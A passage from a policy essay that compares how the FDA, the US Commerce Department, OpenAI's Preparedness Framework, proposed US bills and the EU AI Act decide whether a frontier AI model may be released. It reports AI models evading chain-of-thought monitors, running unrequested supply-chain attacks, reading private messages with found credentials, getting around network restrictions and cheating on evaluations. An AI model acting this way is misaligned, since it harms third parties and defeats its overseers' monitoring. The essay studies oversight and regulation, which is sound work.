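| Hearing | The company can ask for one before withdrawal | None; private talks after the shutdown |
| Record of reasons | The order must state its findings | A letter that named a risk but gave no evidence |
| Appeal | A federal appeals court | None offered in the letters; limited review by courts |

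The department's legal authority was the most contested issue. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. The rule cited in the letter covers military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, it is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model. The user never receives the model's weights, and regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

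The department could reply that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that answers useful for a cyberattack might themselves be controlled technology. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face. But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online.

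A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, arguing that the law did not cover access to the models. Such lawsuits are difficult because the 2018 export law exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency in court.

The government also gave little explanation for the order. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the danger that foreign military intelligence might use the models but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether officials had tested other companies'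 models against the same standard and whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the export law.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

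The FDA's procedure sometimes works less well in practice than its rules suggest. Companies usually withdraw a drug when the agency asks, so few cases reach a hearing, and the public may learn little about the discussions behind the withdrawal. The right to a hearing still matters in those discussions, because a company that thinks the evidence is weak can insist on having it tested. But a company can also delay withdrawal by using that right. In October 2020 the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

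Drug law also lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug poses an imminent hazard, and the company then gets an expedited hearing. The secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Even then, doctors had about 90 days to move their patients to other treatments.

### Acting fast without improvising

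Ninety days would be far too long for a serious jailbreak. If one person discovers it and the number of people who know it doubles every day, about 1,000 will know it after ten days. Nobody can undo the theft of a hospital's records, but a company can switch a hosted model back on within a day. A temporary shutdown can therefore be worthwhile even when officials think the danger is fairly unlikely.

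Many of the order's critics accept that the government should be able to block a model. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a commentary on the dispute, denies that there was any jailbreak but agrees that the White House needs to be able to take a model like Fable 5 offline. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, and Amodei had called for such a power days before he received Lutnick's letter.

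Urgency can justify acting before a hearing, but it doesn't explain why the government published no standard or evidence in the 18 days that followed. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 had no warning and no say in the decision. The five senators feared that such customers would switch to Chinese models, which may be weaker but can't be turned off overnight by American officials.

The use of improvised powers may also discourage people from reporting problems. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about a weakness, as a responsible tester should, and within days the model was withdrawn worldwide. Without an agreed measure of severity, the next tester cannot know whether a report will lead to a repair or a shutdown, and a company that has invested billions in the developer may choose not to report a weakness.

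Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the June order. Knowing this may make developers more cooperative. But a company that fears a shutdown may agree to changes that do little for safety, because it has no hearing where it can contest them.

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government uses blunt tools because it has no trusted way to evaluate models and no proportionate remedies. For example, it could have asked Anthropic to send all of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to a weaker model while engineers studied the jailbreak. For more serious cases, Congress could allow an immediate suspension that lapses after a week unless officials give written reasons and a hearing. Under that rule, Fable 5 would have gone offline just as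 quickly on June 12, but by June 19 officials would have had to explain what the jailbreak let people do that they couldn't already do with GPT-5.5.

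## GPT-6 Astra: a developer judges its own model

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline because officials did not trust Anthropic's judgement of its risk. Nobody is known to have overruled OpenAI's judgement of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on September 3, 2026. OpenAI defined the danger levels, tested the model, placed it at the highest level for cyberattacks and decided that its own safeguards were good enough for release.

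### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sets two capability thresholds each for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI that speeds up AI research. The thresholds describe what a model can do and, unlike the numerical risk limits used for reactors, give no probability of harm.

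| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber ability | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same |
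| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour if many staff use it | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model; no further development until it has specified what they must be |

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give real help with complex intrusions. A Critical model can do much the same, but across many systems and without a person guiding it.

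An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the company's board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent.

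OpenAI had already slowed model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

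On September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical, the first time the company had used that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. That score was suspect because Astra might have seen the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

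This is strong evidence of ability, but one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. The security firm Irregular also tested the model, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements but no success on any challenge in its hardest category, "Elite". OpenAI could have argued for keeping Astra at High, but it chose the stricter label. In August it had also tightened its controls while the evidence was still inconclusive. On this question, it therefore put the burden of proof on anyone claiming the model was less dangerous.

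It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule on development. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified the necessary safeguards, but the company continued some smaller-scale training and testing of Astra throughout August. OpenAI could reply that on August 7 it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that by September 1 it had written the new requirements. Both readings fit the framework's wording, and OpenAI decides which one applies.

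OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. On August 18 the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its announcements from October 7 to November 9. A drug company in the same position would have been writing the approval standard while its product was under review.

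### What OpenAI showed, and to whom

No federal law required OpenAI to prove anything before launching Astra. In May, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026), but its announcements about Astra mention no authority that had to approve the release.

It is uncertain whether the US government reviewed the model before release. In August OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies" on testing, and the federal framework allowed it to do so voluntarily. *Path to Astra* mentions no government review. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), counts the government among Astra's first testers, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did test a version before release.

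The public got OpenAI's own account of Astra's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. The comparison is partly unfair to Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the launch, says the company's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts in each test from an attacking model it had not used in training, to check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks.

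The system card also reports a weakness in a safeguard OpenAI relies on. Its monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. Astra could control that text much better than its predecessors. When testers told models to write their reasoning in an unusual way, such as only in lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When testers told it to carry out sabotage secretly, it sometimes evaded the monitors. OpenAI had to instruct the model to do most of this, and it found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new evidence that the model behaves well, but the system card doesn't state the limit.

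The release was also partial. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and a programme for defenders was to come later. This restriction resembles a narrow drug label, except that OpenAI can enforce it directly because the model runs on its own servers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

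### Opposite results from two testers

On September 28 AISI reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other organisations use in order to reach those organisations. The targets were outside Astra's assigned task. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra carried out these attacks in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

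OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was the better behaved of the two.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | OpenAI | 56% | 0% |
| More serious warnings in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 | 34 |
| Carries out an unrequested supply-chain attack in simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

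These results can all be right. OpenAI built the first test in response to the Hugging Face incident, and a model can stop one kind of misbehaviour without becoming more careful in general. In some of the cases that drew warnings in the second test, Astra read private messages using a credential it had found. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, even though it received fewer warnings overall. On September 9 OpenAI added to the system card that seeing no failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

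A developer and an outside tester also ask different questions. In August AISI disclosed that agents in an earlier test had taken action against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI uses "deliberately permissive conditions", with some filters off, to find out what models can do before the public gets them. OpenAI responded by stressing that AISI had disabled the classifiers and given the agents live internet access, and added that only two of the 19 events involved its model.

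A developer may see a test without classifiers as a test of a product it doesn't sell. If the classifiers stop 99% of such attacks, Astra's rate falls from 29.2% to about 0.3%. A tester wants to know what happens if the classifiers fail, or if someone steals the model and runs it without them. The comparison with Sol matters even when the classifiers work, because if they stop the same share of attacks from both models, Astra will still carry out 4.6 times as many as Sol (29.2/6.3). OpenAI could answer that it had strengthened the safeguards for Astra, but a critic could reply that Astra is also better at evading monitors. Only a test of the finished product would settle that, and AISI did not design its test to be one.

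### One model, three measurements

Even a single tester can get very different results from the same runs. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a weakness in the test.

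To see why the choice matters so much, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three.

- If a cheat counts as a failure, it succeeds on 4 of 10, or 40%, so its time horizon is below 40 hours.
- If the tester leaves out the cheats, it succeeds on 4 of 7, or 57%, and its horizon is above 40 hours.
- If a cheat counts as a success, it succeeds on 7 of 10, or 70%, and its horizon is longer still.

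An employer would count cheating as failure because the work didn't get done. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate its ability. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating may overestimate it, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. A regulator worried about agents escaping from their test environment might count some cheating as success, since finding a gap in the test's defences is a hacking skill.

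OpenAI's framework has no threshold in hours, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a regulator nevertheless required extra safeguards above 40 hours, Sol would need them by two of METR's three figures but not by the lowest. Whoever chooses the scoring rule can therefore decide whether the model exceeds the threshold. A developer who chooses it after seeing the results has the same freedom as a drug company that chooses its analysis plan after seeing the trial data.

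### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No regulator had ordered the decision, so it is the best evidence that a developer can reject its own product.

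The decision followed another pause. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around the company's network restrictions on September 20, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The same report describes OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 18. Throughout training, OpenAI now asks its teams for a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that a model behaves as intended. The company accepts that this will slow releases.

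OpenAI kept releasing other models. By November 10 its website listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models, but still not GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had also announced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for security work. Outsiders cannot tell how close the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was, or whether a rival's launch would have changed it.

### Policies that change under competition

OpenAI has changed its standards before. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had once promised not to release any model above "medium risk". The April 2025 revision dropped that rule and allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

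Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. A pause by one company may achieve little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But a pledge that depends on having a lead does not apply when companies are level, which is when they have the most reason to neglect safety.

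The rule p < B/(B + H) shows where this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose the harm from a company's model is 99 times the benefit, so a release is acceptable only if the chance of harm is below 1%. If a rival has released a similar model that would cause 90% of the harm anyway, the company's release adds a harm of only 9.9B. Adjusting only the harm raises the limit to 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. But the rival's customers already get most of the benefit too, and if the added benefit also falls by 90%, the limit returns to 1%. The company's revenue may not fall in the same proportion, so it has a reason to adjust the harm and leave the benefit unchanged.

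### Should the developer be the judge?

| | OpenAI's framework | What happened with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What must someone show? | Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | OpenAI published tests of refusals, behaviour and monitoring |
| Who must show it? | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's staff, with some outside testing |
| Who judges? | The chief executive or his delegate, after internal advice | OpenAI |
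| What happens during the dispute? | No release; development only with safeguards | Some training stopped and some continued; after release, Astra stayed on sale |
| How can anyone reverse the decision? | The board can overrule it | OpenAI can restrict or withdraw the model at any time |

The developer knows the model best because its staff watch the training, can test versions that don't refuse requests, and can read the reasoning behind an action. OpenAI found the decline in monitoring itself, and an outside agency with a month's access might have missed it. The developer can also act fast. OpenAI went from its conclusion about Astra to a public announcement overnight, while the June order sets no deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered.

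The main argument against leaving the decision to the developer is that it profits from a release but bears only a small part of the harm if something goes wrong. OpenAI's framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently minimize", so an outsider can't show that the company has broken the rule. If the internal advisers disagreed about Astra, the framework doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish their objections, whereas the FDA published its statistician's case against aducanumab. OpenAI can also rewrite its thresholds if they become inconvenient.

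The developer's knowledge of its model is a good reason for it to run the tests, but not for it to judge the results. Drug companies also know their products best, and they run the trials while the FDA decides. Speed is a reason to let a developer stop on its own authority, as OpenAI did in August and September, but a weaker reason to let it go ahead on its own authority, since nobody can undo a serious cyberattack.

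OpenAI has moved some way towards accepting this. On November 30 it called for shared capability thresholds that developers would cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, so that careful companies would not lose out to careless ones. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, developers would first have to prove that they can monitor their systems well enough. Astra would have been a hard case under that test because its reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

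## Bills in Congress and the EU AI Act: where each draws the line

OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds would need legal force, since a company can drop a voluntary promise when a rival refuses to match it. Members of Congress have drafted several bills on frontier models, and Anthropic has written one too, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. The European Union already has a law in force, but it does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

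The proposals differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to release a model and estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use it to kill 1,000 people within a year. An outside evaluator estimates the chance at 1 in 100. Both have explained their reasoning, and neither can refute the other.

The expected number of deaths is 0.1 by the developer's estimate and 10 by the evaluator's. Under the rule p < B/(B + H), the developer and evaluator would both release the model if the harm were less than 99 times the benefit, and both would hold it back if the harm were more than 9,999 times the benefit. Between those ratios, the decision depends on whose estimate is used. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 200 and the geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, and people could disagree about which to use.

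### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over whatever the testing required, including the model's code, weights and training data. Nobody could release a covered model, even by publishing its weights for free, without meeting these duties. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

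The bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The department would test the model and send the developer a report on its risks, but the developer could lawfully release the model however bad the report was. The bill therefore requires testing but not approval. In the example, even if government testers agreed with the evaluator, the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

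The bill is vaguer about timing, since it sets no deadline for the tests and does not define when a developer has finished taking part. An official who disliked a model could keep asking for more material, and the developer could not release the model without supplying it. The developer might respond that it had met every request so far. The bill provides no appeal, so the two sides would have to argue under general administrative law about whether the developer had done enough.

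The testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which range from weapons in the hands of foreign adversaries to damage to the labour market. The term also covers any case in which a system acts contrary to its instructions, even if nobody is harmed. Read literally, the definition would include a chatbot that wrote 300 words when its operator asked for 200. Such a broad definition causes few problems in a programme that only collects data, but it would be useless as a standard for refusing approval.

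The bill's stated purpose is to collect data. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Hawley argued that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". The department would have to recommend a permanent system, which might include licensing, within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence first makes sense because good tests are still scarce.

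The blog post *Review* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2025) objects that compulsory disclosure with penalties is already a "de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly turn into active regulation. The sponsors might not mind, since their bill calls for licensing options. The post also notes that the bill provides no new money, which seems the more serious problem because the department would need specialists and a lot of computing power to test models as thoroughly as their developers do.

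### Sixty days for the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. According to the government technology site MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations.

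The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed the deadline. The June order, by contrast, lets developers decide whether to offer any access.

In the example, the NSA decides. If it sides with the evaluator by day 60, it can recommend stronger filters or a smaller launch, and the developer can't release the model until it complies. If the NSA hasn't decided by then, the model goes on sale even though nobody has refuted the estimate of 1 in 100. Drugs could also go on sale by default if the regulator didn't act in time, until Congress abolished that rule in 1962.

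There is a reasonable argument for letting a model go on sale if the agency misses its deadline. Otherwise, an understaffed agency could block new models by doing nothing, and nobody would see what the public had lost. But developers choose when to submit their models, so they could overwhelm the agency. If the NSA could review four models at once and each took the full 60 days, it would finish about 24 a year. Any models beyond that would go on sale unreviewed, and a rushed reviewer might well skip the wrong ones. Congress could instead let a developer ask a judge to order a decision once the deadline had passed, which would put pressure on officials without releasing the model.

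Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. He also denies that the bill would stifle innovation. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he says the bill is meant to ensure that the country can deploy AI safely and still win the race.

Giving this job to the NSA has drawbacks. The agency knows a great deal about hacking, partly because it breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own use for a model that finds security flaws. Much of its evidence would be classified, which would make a recommendation hard to contest. The bill lists the abilities to look for, but MeriTalk's account mentions no level of risk at which the NSA must object. Without one, two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a 1 in 100 risk is too high.

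### A pause, then approval

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a regulator much closer to the FDA. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or shut it down.

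The House version covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. The new secretary would adjust the figure every year. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that development would stop until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model, or deploy an unreleased one.

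The pause has no fixed end. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted the pause over might fill them with anyone available. Read literally, the ban on fine-tuning would also prevent a developer from retraining a model to fix a newly discovered weakness.

During the pause, the model would stay unreleased whichever estimate was right, so nobody would have to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Once the department was running, its officials would decide. Under an approval requirement, the developer normally loses if the evidence is inconclusive, so the evaluator's estimate would probably be enough to keep the model off the market. The probabilities might not matter if the misuse involved a biological weapon. In a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal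 Agency*, Casar says the bill would immediately halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons.

Sanders and Casar's bill would make superintelligence illegal whatever the evidence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early summary, defined it partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which could arguably have covered models already on sale. The September press release narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a domain. A person who recklessly broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

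A permanent ban makes sense if H is so large that no realistic estimate of p could be low enough. Some AI company employees believe this. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and does not want anyone to take that gamble. Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

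Opponents reply that slowing American development would help foreign competitors. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic ban would start whether or not other countries joined. President Trump rejects the whole approach. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in".

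### A duty of care and a power to block

Three senators have been negotiating a bill that would leave models on sale unless the government objected. They are John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on the terms. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

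In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a court valued each life at $10 million, and 1,000 deaths at $10 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk would be worth $1 million by the developer's estimate of the probability (1 in 10,000) and $100 million by the evaluator's (1 in 100). If the safeguard cost $20 million and the developer left it out, the developer would have met its duty of care by its own estimate but not by the evaluator's.

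So a duty of care alone doesn't settle the example, and courts usually apply one only after somebody has been hurt. The power to block would matter more. Officials would decide first, and a judge might make the final decision. A judge who only asked whether the officials had acted reasonably would probably uphold a block based on the evaluator's report, but one who weighed the evidence afresh might not, because the government could not refute the developer. Whether the block would stay in place during the lawsuit also matters a great deal, since a model may be obsolete within a year or two.

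The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Klobuchar said developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. The bill would also override state AI laws, the part of such proposals that safety groups have fought hardest.

### Anthropic's draft: persuading a judge

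Anthropic's bill would make the government go to court first. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft, which Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress. The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion.

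These developers would test their models, publish safety plans and reports, and open themselves to regular review by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an "imminent" risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The government could stop a release only if all of the following were true:

- the model posed a foreseeable risk, in the near term, of death or serious injury to over 50 people or of damage above $1 billion;
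- the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control;
- the Commerce Department had persuaded a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model.

No other federal agency could suspend a model. If this had been the law in June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to show a judge what people could do with Fable 5's jailbreak, instead of sending Anthropic a letter.

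The limits of 50 people and $1 billion describe how large the harm must be but not how likely. In the example, 1,000 deaths is far above the limit, but the draft's summary gives no probability at which a risk becomes "foreseeable". A judge who required an attack to be more likely than not would find even the evaluator's estimate of 1% too low, while one who required only a real and serious chance might find it high enough. The wording that Baker Botts reports could support either test.

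Whichever question the judge asked, the Commerce Department would have to do the persuading. If the judge found neither estimate more convincing, the department would probably lose, and the model would be on sale throughout the case. If the evaluator feared a nerve gas attack, the department could not ask the judge to act, because chemical weapons are not on the list.

A threshold based only on the size of the harm also produces odd results. A model certain to help someone kill 40 people would fall outside the power to block, while one with a 1 in 100 chance of helping someone kill 1,000 might fall within it, although the expected number of deaths is only 10. The NRC's advisers proposed in 1980 that one large disaster be treated as worse than the same number of separate deaths. There is a case for that, but a sharp cutoff at 50 deaths is a crude way to do it.

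The draft's main attraction is that an independent judge would examine the evidence under a published standard, which would protect companies from an official with a grudge. The obvious criticism is that one of the companies it would regulate wrote it and set a high threshold. Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading AI companies have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That doesn't show that the power would never be used, because the test is based on future risk. But the attack on Hugging Face, for example, might not have met it.

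Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so in an emergency, but it is less clear whether a judge could assess a new jailbreak that quickly.

### Making developers publish their own limits

Some members of Congress would require only disclosure. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with over $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. The draft defines such a risk with the same figures as Anthropic's, 50 people or $1 billion, but leaves developers to assess it and does not use the figures as grounds for blocking a release. Violations could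 cost up to $1 million a day.

In the example, the developer would decide. It would have to publish its thresholds and explain how it manages the risk, and people could then criticise it for dismissing the evaluator, but disclosure would not keep the model off the market.

The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, complained that it would turn the current minimum under state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that the draft addressed catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. Supporters could reply that one national rule is easier for a company to follow than a different one in each state.

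Obernolte and Trahan then wrote a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines deployment to exclude giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it, so a developer could bring in outside testers without triggering the duties that come with a release.

### Europe: release first, explain at the same time

The EU's AI Act requires checks before sale for some high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", or risk that could spread widely through society. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. Unless it is, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious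 incidents.

Independent experts drew up a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, that sets out one way to comply with the Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes its own criteria for accepting systemic risk, usually as a series of capability levels, and leaves a margin for error. It promises to proceed with a model only if the risk is acceptable by those criteria. By the time of release it normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report with its reasoning and test results, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

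Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused in 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, but a decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

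Under the EU rules, the developer in the example decides first. Suppose its published limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mass-casualty attack. Its own estimate is well below that, and the evaluator's is ten times the limit. The code calls for developers to allow for uncertainty, so a cautious one would not simply ignore the evaluator, but the code contains no formula for combining the two estimates. If the developer went ahead, the model would go on sale and the AI Office would receive the developer's reasoning. The Commission could then investigate, but it would have to substantiate its concern. The evaluator's estimate of 1 in 100 might be enough if it were well argued. In the meantime, the model would be available to users in Europe and to attackers.

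The European approach avoids the delay of a compulsory review and uses what the developer knows about its own model. Unlike the voluntary policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, it lets a public authority enforce the developer's promises with large fines. But developers who write their own criteria can still make them lenient, and the Commission has to notice when they do. For an open-weight model, a review after release also comes too late, and European law doesn't require one before release.

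### The texts side by side

These are the legal standards in each text or, where the sponsors have not published one, in the reported terms.

| | Trigger | Standard of risk | Who must prove it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | More than 10²⁶ operations | None; the developer must take part in testing | Nobody | The developer |
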